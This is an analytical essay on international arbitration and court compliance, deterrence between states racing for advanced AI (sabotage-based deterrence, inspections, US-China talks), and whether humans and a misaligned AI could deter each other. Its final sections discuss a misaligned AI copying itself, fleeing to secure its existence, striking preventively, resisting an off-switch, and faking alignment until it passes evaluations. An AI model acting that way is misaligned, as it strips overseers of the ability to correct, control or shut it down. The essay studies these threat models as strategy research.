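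The Pope had no power to bind either side, but he could propose that Argentina give up the islands in exchange for most of the disputed sea. Both governments could also make concessions to him without appearing to yield to each other. Argentina's change of government probably mattered as much as the terms, since the military government had not answered a similar offer.

In the early 1980s the United States armed rebels against the left-wing government of Nicaragua and mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued in 1984. The United States argued that the ICJ had no jurisdiction, lost on that point, and refused to take part in the rest of the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. It also withdrew its general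 acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, under a new government friendlier to Washington, and never received the compensation.

China's maps mark its claim to most of the South China Sea with a line of dashes. In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had joined. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside the line, and that it had violated the rights of the Philippines. China called the ruling void and kept the artificial islands it had built. Ships from the two countries have since clashed repeatedly.

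Other governments now cite the award as a statement of what China may not do, which is the role that law plays in Hadfield and Weingast's model. But they have not coordinated to punish China. The United States restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies in 2020 for helping to build the islands, but most of China's trading partners did not.

### How often states obey

Seventy-five states accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). Each agrees in advance that any other state that has done the same may sue it. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. The 75 states make up 39% of the UN's members. The share was 60% in 1950 and 34% in the mid-2000s, according to a calculation by the legal scholar Eric Posner, cited by Llamzon.

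Many of these states exclude the cases that worry them most. The Philippines, for example, excludes disputes it considers essentially domestic. Canada narrowed its terms in 2023 and now requires six months' notice before another state sues, which gives it time to change the terms again. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, regards this as in effect a withdrawal. But states can also consent to jurisdiction through particular treaties, hundreds of which send disputes to the ICJ.

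States appear to comply with most international court rulings. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* (Mitchell and Hensel, 2007) followed up 29 rulings by the International Court of Justice (ICJ) and its predecessor. Both sides carried out 25 without further litigation and three more after another appeal to the court. The exception was a 1997 judgment about a dam project on the Danube, which Hungary and Slovakia were still discussing ten years later. Democracy made little difference, since both sides eventually complied in all nine cases between two non-democracies.

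This count leaves out Nicaragua's case against the United States, which did not concern a claim to land, a river or the sea. It also depends on what counts as compliance. Mitchell and Hensel count Iceland as having complied with two 1974 rulings about fishing, but Constanze Schulte's 2004 book, as quoted by Garay and colleagues, lists the fisheries dispute among four in which states openly disregarded the court. Another of the four was the Corfu Channel case, in which Albania refused to pay Britain for damage to British warships. The two countries carried out a settlement in 1996, 47 years after the judgment.

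Even a ruling that both sides accept may not end the conflict. By 2002, El Salvador and Honduras had marked only 120 miles of their 233-mile border, and armed incidents had occurred almost every year. Honduras complained to the Security Council that El Salvador was not complying. Mitchell and Hensel count the case as a success because both sides had generally carried out the ruling. Paulson (2004) cites the ICJ registrar's warning that governments' declarations may not match their conduct, and that a judgment's effects may take years to appear.

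Paulson's own figures are less encouraging. He found full compliance with 80% of the ICJ's decisions between 1946 and 1987, but only 60% between 1987 and 2004. Matei Alexianu estimated in 2023 that states obey the court's provisional measures, which are orders to protect the parties' rights until the final judgment, only about half the time.

All of these rates are hard to interpret, because states choose which disputes go to court. Suppose a group of states could bear to lose 30 of every 100 disputes, took only those 30 to court, and always obeyed. The court would have a perfect compliance record, but nobody could infer from it what the states would do in the other 70. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) attributes this objection to the legal scholar Yuval Shany, and replies that the studies include sensitive disputes over territory. In one of these, Libya and Chad had fought during the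 1980s over the Aozou Strip, on their border. In 1994 the ICJ awarded it to Chad, and Libya withdrew its troops within four months.

Another test for selection is to look at states that did not want to be in court. Shigeru Oda, a judge at the ICJ, expected them to defy its judgments. Llamzon examined final judgments after the Nicaragua case and found that how a case reached the court did not reliably predict whether the loser obeyed. This weakens the objection without removing it, because even the unwilling states had earlier accepted the court's jurisdiction and had not withdrawn. The Libyan case is good evidence that a ruling can get a state to withdraw its troops, but Libya could lose a strip of desert without endangering its survival.

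### Do institutions matter, or only power?

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95) that institutions have little independent effect on what states do. In his view, powerful states design them to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. He also argued that states care about relative gains, so a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if it expects a rival to gain more. A realist like Mearsheimer could explain the Alabama payment by saying that Britain wanted good relations with the United States and would have found a way to get them without a tribunal.

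Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995) that governments would not put so much effort into institutions that made no difference. They agreed that states act out of self-interest and that power shapes institutions. But self-interested states often fail to cooperate because they lack information or doubt one another's promises, and institutions can help with both. They also thought that states worry about relative gains only in some circumstances, and that institutions can help them agree how to divide gains.

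The border between Venezuela and Guyana offers some support to each side. In 1899 an arbitral tribunal awarded Britain, which then ruled Guyana, most of a disputed region west of the Essequibo River. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*, Venezuela accepted the result for six decades. Guyana's evidence for this includes at least 16 official Venezuelan maps showing the 1899 border, according to *‘Venezuela accepted 1899 Award for over 60 years’* from Guyana's Department of Public Information.

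Venezuela declared the award void in 1962, citing a lawyer's memorandum alleging that the arbitrators had made a political deal. By then Britain was preparing to leave, and a much weaker state was about to take over the border. Realists would expect a challenge at about that time. They would find it harder to explain why Venezuela had helped mark out the border and kept to it for so long, although Britain's strength may be part of the reason.

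Guyana took its border dispute with Venezuela to the ICJ in 2018, and the hearings ended in May 2026. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026) reports that Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, repeated on 20 November that her country would not accept the court's decisions. The judges have not yet ruled on the border.

### When survival is at stake

24 Chasa's *Венецуела* reports that Guyana has told the ICJ that Venezuela's claim to more than 70% of Guyana's territory threatens its existence. A small state may welcome a court in such a dispute because it could not win a war. No international court has settled a dispute in which a great power's survival was at stake.

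A court would have been of little use in the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis lasted thirteen days, while cases at the ICJ usually take years. Judges might well have found the Soviet missiles lawful, because Cuba had agreed to accept them, but Kennedy would hardly have left them there for that reason. He and Khrushchev needed a bargain over military power. A court also can't help a victim that no longer exists. Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract in which humans and AI promise not to destroy each other would fail because nobody would be left to sue, and the same problem applies to such a promise between states.

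In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of war, but it could not decide whether either would be lawful in self-defence when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote.

The ICJ has also failed to stop a great power's war. Ukraine sued Russia there two days after the invasion of February 2022, and in March the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations. Russia continued the war, and its veto keeps the Security Council from acting against it.

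Arms-control treaties with inspections have done more to reduce the danger between great powers. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each country sent inspectors to the other's bases to check. If either had caught the other cheating, it could have left the treaty and rebuilt its own missiles. The United States did leave in 2019, after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

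Inspections limit what a state can hide, which addresses one of the causes of war in the bargaining model. Suppose a state hides some missiles and each inspection has only a 10% chance of finding them. If inspectors make 18 independent visits a year, the number New START allowed, the chance that at least one visit finds the missiles is about 85%. The other side then has a good chance of responding before the hidden missiles change the balance of power.

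The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. Western governments did not understand its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

Even the successful nuclear treaties left both countries able to destroy each other's cities, and each side could withdraw. The treaties made deterrence cheaper and less tense but did not replace it. Humanity would probably survive a nuclear war, so there is little reason to credit courts and treaties with preventing extinction. There is a better case that they prevented some smaller wars and reduced the number of weapons available for a large one.

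Without an enforcer, arbitration is likely to work only under these conditions:

1. **Repeated dealings.** A state that expects more disputes, trade or treaties has a reason to protect its reputation by obeying a ruling that it dislikes.
2. **Parties that persist and can be identified.** Others must be able to tell who broke the ruling, and that party must still exist later to suffer the consequences. Libya could not have escaped the judgment over the Aozou Strip by changing its name.
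3. **Observable compliance.** Troops leaving a desert are easy to see, but a secret laboratory is not. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) sets out the argument that states would obey interim orders more often if they had to publish reports on what they had done.
4. **Losses small enough to accept.** The loser must prefer the award to what it could get by fighting, after counting the costs of war and of a damaged reputation.

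## Deterrence between states that race to build advanced AI

A government that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI faces an extreme form of the commitment problem. The rival may promise to use its AI peacefully, but once it has that power, nobody can hold it to the promise. Some strategists therefore expect governments to threaten one another's AI projects, and they hope these threats could prevent a war.

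In an AI race, human governments are still the parties to the conflict, and AI is what they compete for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other does. They object that this model understates the dangers to a country that races, which include losing control of its own AI. Suppose we subtract 1.5 points from any country that races to account for those dangers. A country that raced alone would then get 2.5 points, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced, and the game would become a stag hunt. But a country that expected its rival to race would still race too, because it would get 0.5 points by racing and 0 by holding back.

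### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, introduced the idea and argue that it already describes how the leading AI powers stand towards each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument has four steps:

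1. A decisive lead in AI would threaten the survival of rival states.
2. Rivals can see such a lead coming.
3. They can sabotage the project before it succeeds.
4. Each state expects this and so does not try for dominance.

The first step depends mainly on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this only made progress ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The state that did this might get superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and with it weapons that no rival could match. If the state lost control of its AI instead, every other state would be in danger too, including its allies.

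The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could get so far ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that using AI to develop better AI could turn a small lead into a very large one. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of research at the old speed.

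The second and third steps depend on the weaknesses of present AI projects, which need enormous data centres and are run by companies that guard their secrets badly. Hendrycks and colleagues think one undiscovered flaw in Slack or in the iPhone's software would be enough to spy on most of these projects. They describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a model's training or make its chips fail more often. It could go on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

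Burying the data centres would protect them from missiles, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their projects, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

### MAIM and nuclear deterrence compared

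Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas a nuclear-armed state threatens to punish an attack after it happens. MAIM is therefore closer to deterrence by denial, which changes what each condition for deterrence requires.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The victim must know who attacked | Rivals must know which project is dangerous |
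| Something valued, within reach | Cities | Data centres, chips and unfinished models |
| Surviving means | Weapons that survive a first strike | Sabotage that works before the project is finished |
| A believed threat | Hard to achieve, since retaliation saves nobody | Easier to achieve, since sabotage may remove the danger |
| An adversary that weighs costs | It must fear retaliation more than it wants the gain | It must think the project too likely to fail |
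| Assurance | A state that does not attack is safe | Rivals spare harmless AI and do not race in secret |

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could not count on retaliation or be sure who had carried out an attack, whereas with nuclear weapons it usually can. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because a state that expects sabotage to ruin its project has less reason to start it, even if it would never learn who was responsible.

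However, a state may go ahead with an AI project if losing the project is all it fears. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND point out that a state that gives up its AI project is about as badly off as if a rival had destroyed it, since it has no project either way.

Suppose a state is considering an AI project that would cost 1 unit and be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage would do no other damage, the project is worth trying unless the chance of sabotage is above 99%. If sabotage would also destroy ordinary data centres worth 50, which the state could have kept by holding back, the project is worth trying only if the chance of sabotage is below 66%. A saboteur who wants to deter the state therefore has to threaten something beyond the project itself, and has to leave the ordinary data centres alone if the state holds back.

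### Seeing the danger in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and on how efficiently a model learns from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost far less to develop than the leading American models, and senior American officials said it surprised them. A rival would also have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories that are developing advanced models, some of which work at several sites. And a state that fears sabotage has a reason to make its progress look slower than it is.

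Striking a harmless AI project or ignoring a dangerous one could be disastrous. Suppose 5 out of every 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and an intelligence agency spots 90% of the dangerous ones but also raises the alarm over 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about nine alarms, roughly half of them false. If a strike were sure to work, a leader who thought that a rival's success would do three times as much harm as a strike would still do better to strike at every alarm.

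Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want inspections to supplement spying. An AI system might inspect a data centre's code and report only whether the centre was building a forbidden model, without revealing any secrets. AI Frontiers objects that such inspectors do not exist yet and may arrive too late. MAIM's supporters did not create the problem of poor visibility, but their second step still assumes that states can see well enough to know when to act.

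States also need to know what would provoke sabotage. Critics say that MAIM lacks clear red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a clear red line, and that red lines do not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid.

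The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice a national blackout, but a company could use a version of Schelling's salami tactics, handing over its research to AI a little at a time while a few employees went on approving the results. The critic David Abecassis also objects that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks of crossing the line. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, the interval would be months or years, and that inspections would let states set an earlier line if necessary.

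### What sabotage would achieve, and what it would risk

Sabotage may only delay a determined state. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Analysts think Stuxnet broke about a thousand centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Sabotage is much harder once a model is complete. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a state destroyed its rival's data centre after training had finished, the rival would still have the model if it had kept a copy elsewhere.

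Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a delay is still useful. A rival that has to protect its project against sabotage has less to spend on research, and may choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. In their view, MAIM only has to hold back superintelligence for some years, until states can verify one another's promises. But this works only if states use the time to build a system of inspections, and a government that thinks sabotage is working may see little reason to accept inspectors.

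Strikes could also lead to a wider war, especially if poor intelligence caused a state to attack too early. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence against a state seeking total power. Either way, a government that believed it was building an ordinary commercial product would probably see a missile strike on its territory as aggression and respond.

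To reduce this risk, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance, and developing better cyberweapons so that states don't need to use missiles. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for bad luck learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate, so the sabotage may stop one project without deterring the next.

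States could attack sooner if they fear losing the chance to act. A government that saw its rival digging an underground data centre would have to act before the work was finished. AI Frontiers predicts that signs of a coming breakthrough would set off a version of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a weaker AI power such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

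The nuclear age offers some evidence of how states react to such fears. Bertrand Russell, though usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did neither, and both countries got the bomb. States have attacked nuclear programmes elsewhere, as Israel did in Iraq in 1981, but their targets could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, so if either sabotages the other's AI, it will probably try to do it secretly. These precedents give only limited comfort, because leaders in the 1960s did not expect a Chinese bomb to make China all-powerful.

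### Whether a leading state could promise restraint

A state in the lead could instead try to convince its rivals that they have less to fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They think a rival would find the promise hard to believe if it were certain that the United States alone would gain overwhelming power. But in practice a rival would be unsure whether AI can give any state such power, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use that power against the rival.

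Suppose a rival thinks that each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The chance of the worst outcome is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If American promises lowered only the last figure, to 20%, the total would fall to 5%. That would be enough to deter a rival willing to attack at 10%, even if the promises left it with some doubt.

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to credible promises. Once a state has powerful AI, it could gain much more by breaking a promise, so a penalty that looks serious today may no longer deter it. Intentions can also change, because the next president may have different aims and overwhelming power may change the aims of whoever holds it. Public promises usually gain credibility because breaking them would damage a leader's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country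 gained by it.

They suggest several ways to make promises more credible, such as changing who can authorise military action or writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that guide an AI model's behaviour. The strongest measures would make it very difficult for the United States to threaten its rivals' survival even if it wanted to. Some of these depend on technology that does not exist.

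A state could also avoid provoking a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American sprint could change this. The paper adds that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two states could both overestimate their chances in a war.

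Verified limits would address both problems. The system Barnett describes would ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and track the production of new chips. It would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Such a system would be easier to set up now than later, because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the chips are in relatively few large data centres. Smuggling, secret stockpiles and military sites closed to inspectors could undermine it.

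### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss AI but have not agreed to any such limits. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, after a summit in Washington, they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence", the name Donald Trump prefers, where the Chinese government writes "AI".

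Before the November summit in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add restrictions because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

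After the summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He said no major military operation should begin without a person taking part (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

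Competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened to respond, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

If an AI system got out of control in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation through the incident channel might prevent retaliation. The channel would be less useful for finding out whether a secret project was close to a breakthrough, because a state hiding such a project would lie. Finding that out would take inspectors, and the published agreements do not provide for any.

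### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

How much a state has to fear from a rival's AI depends heavily on whether its own nuclear forces could still threaten that rival. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI might weaken a state's second-strike capability by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, making missile defence far more effective, or confusing the people who decide whether to launch.

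Submarines are hard to find because radar and light do not travel far through seawater. AI could look for faint patterns in data from many sensors, but it cannot find a signal that no sensor has picked up. An attacker would also have to destroy nearly all the submarines at about the same time. If it had a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines at sea, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, it would have only a 35% chance of sinking them all. But a breakthrough that revealed one submarine might reveal the others too, so a state with many submarines would be safer if it also had other weapons.

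Mobile launchers are easier to see but can move after a satellite spots them. A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres half an hour later, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If AI helped cut the delay between sighting and impact to ten minutes, the area would shrink to about 310 square kilometres. But a missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, however quickly AI analyses the satellite images, so the attacker would need weapons much closer to the target or missiles that it could redirect in flight.

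A missile shield would have to stop almost every warhead, because one that stopped 95% of 200 would still let ten through. Outside the atmosphere, light decoys travel along the same path as real warheads because there is no air to slow them. AI might become better at telling them apart, but the opponent would then try to build better decoys.

Attacks on command systems might be an easier way to prevent retaliation, and governments have prepared for similar attacks. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known in the West as the "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues warn that weaker states may be tempted to automate their launch decisions in response to AI. An automated system could respond to a false alarm, and an enemy might trick it. The Shenzhen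 understanding would rule out automating launch decisions for the United States and China, if they kept to it.

Several recent assessments doubt that AI could disarm a major nuclear power. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argued in a 2025 essay for RAND that states could respond with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study by Coates which concludes that a state would probably not gain lasting dominance just by being the only one with powerful AI. To be safe from retaliation, that state would have to solve several hard technical problems at once. These are judgements about technology that nobody has built, and they are more convincing for the next few years than for a world with superintelligence. They also apply more to the United States and Russia than to countries with small arsenals.

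A leader would also have to trust an untested plan, since no state can rehearse a surprise attack on every enemy submarine, launcher and command post. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears can be dangerous. A state that wrongly believed it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might launch early in a crisis.

### Which conditions survive

As long as governments control both sides, they will still weigh the possible loss of their cities. If their nuclear forces also remain secure, a state that falls behind in AI can still deter an attack on its survival. This makes a preventive war less tempting, but it also weakens the first step in the argument for MAIM, because a rival's lead is less of a threat. MAIM would matter most if AI put second-strike forces at risk, which is also when the pressure to attack early would be greatest.

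The weakest conditions for MAIM are identification and assurance. States cannot reliably tell a dangerous project from a harmless one, and a state that holds back cannot be sure that its rivals are doing the same. Inspections could strengthen both, but the United States and China have not agreed to any.

States can sabotage a rival's project more easily at present because the largest projects need so many chips in so few places, but this may not last. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls 3- to 60-fold each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years, with the same chips and training time. At the highest rate, it would take fewer than 30 after two years. The most advanced projects would probably still fill enormous data centres, but rivals would find it much harder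 to locate every smaller project that had become dangerous.

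## Whether humans and advanced AI could deter each other

When governments threaten each other over AI, the leaders on both sides have cities and lives to lose. A misaligned AI acting for itself would have no cities to lose, and it might run in many places at once, so the loss of any one copy might not matter to it. Whether threats could deter such an AI, or deter humans from attacking it, depends first on how powerful it is.

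### Three bands of AI power

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three bands by power. Humans can reliably control low-power AI, even if its goals conflict with theirs. Salib and Goldstein put existing systems in this band, reasoning that a company could turn off a model such as GPT-4 instantly. High-power AI could reliably overpower humanity. Moderate-power AI is too strong for humans to control reliably but too weak to defeat them without risk or loss.

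Deterrence is relevant only for moderate-power AI. Humans have no need to deter a system they can switch off, and no threat would restrain an AI that could win a war at no risk to itself. Goldstein compares high-power AI to people who step on anthills. Bargaining theory does not apply there because the ants cannot do enough harm to deter the people.

The middle band may be very wide. An AI could ignore the losses and expense of war only if it were almost certain to win, could make its weapons cheaply, and could win before humans had time to wreck the factories and power plants it wanted. An AI could be much cleverer than any person and still fall short of this. At the other end of the band, an AI of only human ability could be dangerous because it can copy itself and work 24 hours a day. Better human defences would shift the boundaries by making the same AI less of a threat. But if AI improves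 quickly, it could pass through the whole band, from controllable to unbeatable, before anyone has set up a stable system of threats.

A war between humans and AI also requires AI systems to act together. Salib and Goldstein think that millions of copies of one model that had identical goals and could coordinate would amount to a single decision-maker. Goldstein adds that loosely organised AIs could still fight a guerrilla war inside a human state.

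### Three reasons why bargaining might fail

In Fearon's bargaining model, both sides do better to settle than to fight. Goldstein, in a July 2025 article in *AI and Society*, accepts this but argues that the common obstacles to a settlement would be unusually large between humans and AI. He focuses on information failures, shifts in power and a lack of focal points.

An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree so much about who would win that no settlement satisfies both. States can estimate each other's strength by counting tanks and studying past wars, but nobody has fought a war against AI, and a system's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect software, and an AI might fight mainly for control of computer networks, a kind of conflict with little history to learn from. Developers can't fully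 explain how their systems reach decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may behave unexpectedly elsewhere.

These difficulties matter only if the two sides make different mistakes. Goldstein expects that they will, because humans and AI may analyse evidence differently and many people will assume that AI can never be more than a docile tool. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and human leaders are certain of winning. They will then demand at least 80%, and the AI will accept the remaining 20% only if it puts its own chance of victory at 25% or less. Bluffing makes matters worse, since a bluff is harder to expose when nobody knows the truth.

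Power shifts are the second obstacle. Developers have found that AI models improve fairly predictably with more data and computing power, and have strong commercial reasons to keep adding both. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and AI systems might also speed up their own improvement. Goldstein thinks sudden shifts are the most dangerous, because gradual ones leave time for a series of small deals. One of his examples, taken from the political scientist Jack Levy, is the completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904, the year Japan attacked Russia.

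Suppose humans would have an 80% chance of winning a war against an AI today but only a 10% chance in a few years, and that war would destroy 20% of everything. By Powell's condition, humans would lose 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of future resources through the shift in power, more than the 20% that fighting destroys, so they would do better to attack now. Waiting would be better only if war destroyed more than 41% of everything. The AI can make the same calculation and might attack first to avoid being caught.

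Two of the most likely subjects of negotiation are whether an AI may improve itself and whether it must accept an off-switch. Any concession on either would weaken the side that made it in later bargaining. If humans let the AI improve itself a little, it would be a little stronger in the next round, and if the AI accepted an off-switch, it would be weaker.

The shift might be slower. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* considers an AI that decides designing its own successor is too risky, because a misaligned AI would have to make sure the successor shared its goals and might find this as hard as humans do. The AI might instead flee and try to secure its own existence. This possibility weakens the case for runaway self-improvement but does not remove the danger of a preventive war. Humans could go on building stronger models, and the AI would then be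 the declining power, with a reason to strike before its replacement was ready.

A lack of focal points affects how far a war goes more than whether it starts. Human enemies often limit their wars by settling on obvious lines, such as a coast, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

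Humans and AI would have few shared limits on which to base such an expectation. Sparing civilians works partly because each side has civilians the other could kill in return. An AI may have none, since any copy could join the fighting. It may also have no territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities, where humans could not bomb them without killing their own people. Tit for tat also requires an equivalent response, and it is hard to say what that would be if an AI poisoned a city's water. Without shared limits at which to stop, a war is more likely to continue until one side is extinct.

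### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these problems. All of them face serious objections.

Better measurement would narrow the disagreement about who would win. He suggests tests of militarily relevant abilities, war games that include AI, and more research into how models work internally. But the AI can influence the results. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately built a misaligned version of its model Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed its evaluations. More fundamentally, even accurate measurement would not solve commitment problems. If humans learned for certain that an AI would overtake them next year, they would have a clearer reason to attack before then.

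Capping AI capabilities would address the cause of power shifts. Governments could limit how fast AI improves and forbid AI systems to improve other AI systems. But those who observed the cap would fall behind those who evaded it, and Salib and Goldstein see many political, geostrategic and practical barriers to banning dangerous AI. The cap would also have to limit the number of copies, since a million copies of a permitted model could be more powerful than one copy of a forbidden one.

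Goldstein proposes creating focal points by making AI more like its human opponents. Designers could give AI systems bodies, or keep military and civilian systems clearly apart. Governments could give AI its own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict could stop at a border. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish "price lists" for military actions. Each human city might be matched with a computer cluster that humans would destroy if the AI destroyed the city. But property that gives an AI something to lose also helps it fight. An AI state with its own power plants and chip factories would be easier to threaten than a scattered network, though it would also be a much more capable enemy. And if the AI kept backups elsewhere, losing a cluster would hurt it far less than losing a city would hurt humans.

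Goldstein's most ambitious proposal is political inclusion. Democracies have rarely fought one another, so he suggests making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or helping them form a democratic state. Copying is a serious problem for the first option. If every copy had a vote, an AI could win an election by running more copies of itself, and if all the copies shared one vote, they might see little reason to respect the result. The evidence also comes entirely from human democracies. One common explanation for the peace between them is that voters avoid wars in which they would fight and die, which would not apply to an AI that could be restored from a backup.

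### Identifying the attacker and finding something to threaten

Even without a lasting settlement, humans might deter an attack from day to day. That would require the same conditions as deterrence between states.

Humans would first have to know who had attacked. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, warn that AI could make this much harder through hard-to-trace cyberattacks, slow-acting biological weapons and disinformation about who was responsible. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of an exercise in which people playing senior American officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Real officials might have to work out whether such agents were serving a foreign government, a criminal gang or themselves. If they blamed the wrong AI, other AIs would learn that good behaviour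 did not protect them.

If every copy of an AI has the same goals, humans don't need to identify which copy attacked, because a threat to those goals applies to all of them. But humans would have to know that the copies all had the same goals, and that no human had taken control of one.

Finding something to threaten is harder because an AI, unlike a person, can have many copies and survives if any one of them does. Suppose humans have a 95% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the rest. They would have about a 60% chance of deleting all the copies if there were ten, and less than a 1% chance if there were a hundred. The threat of deletion is therefore weak once an AI has spread.

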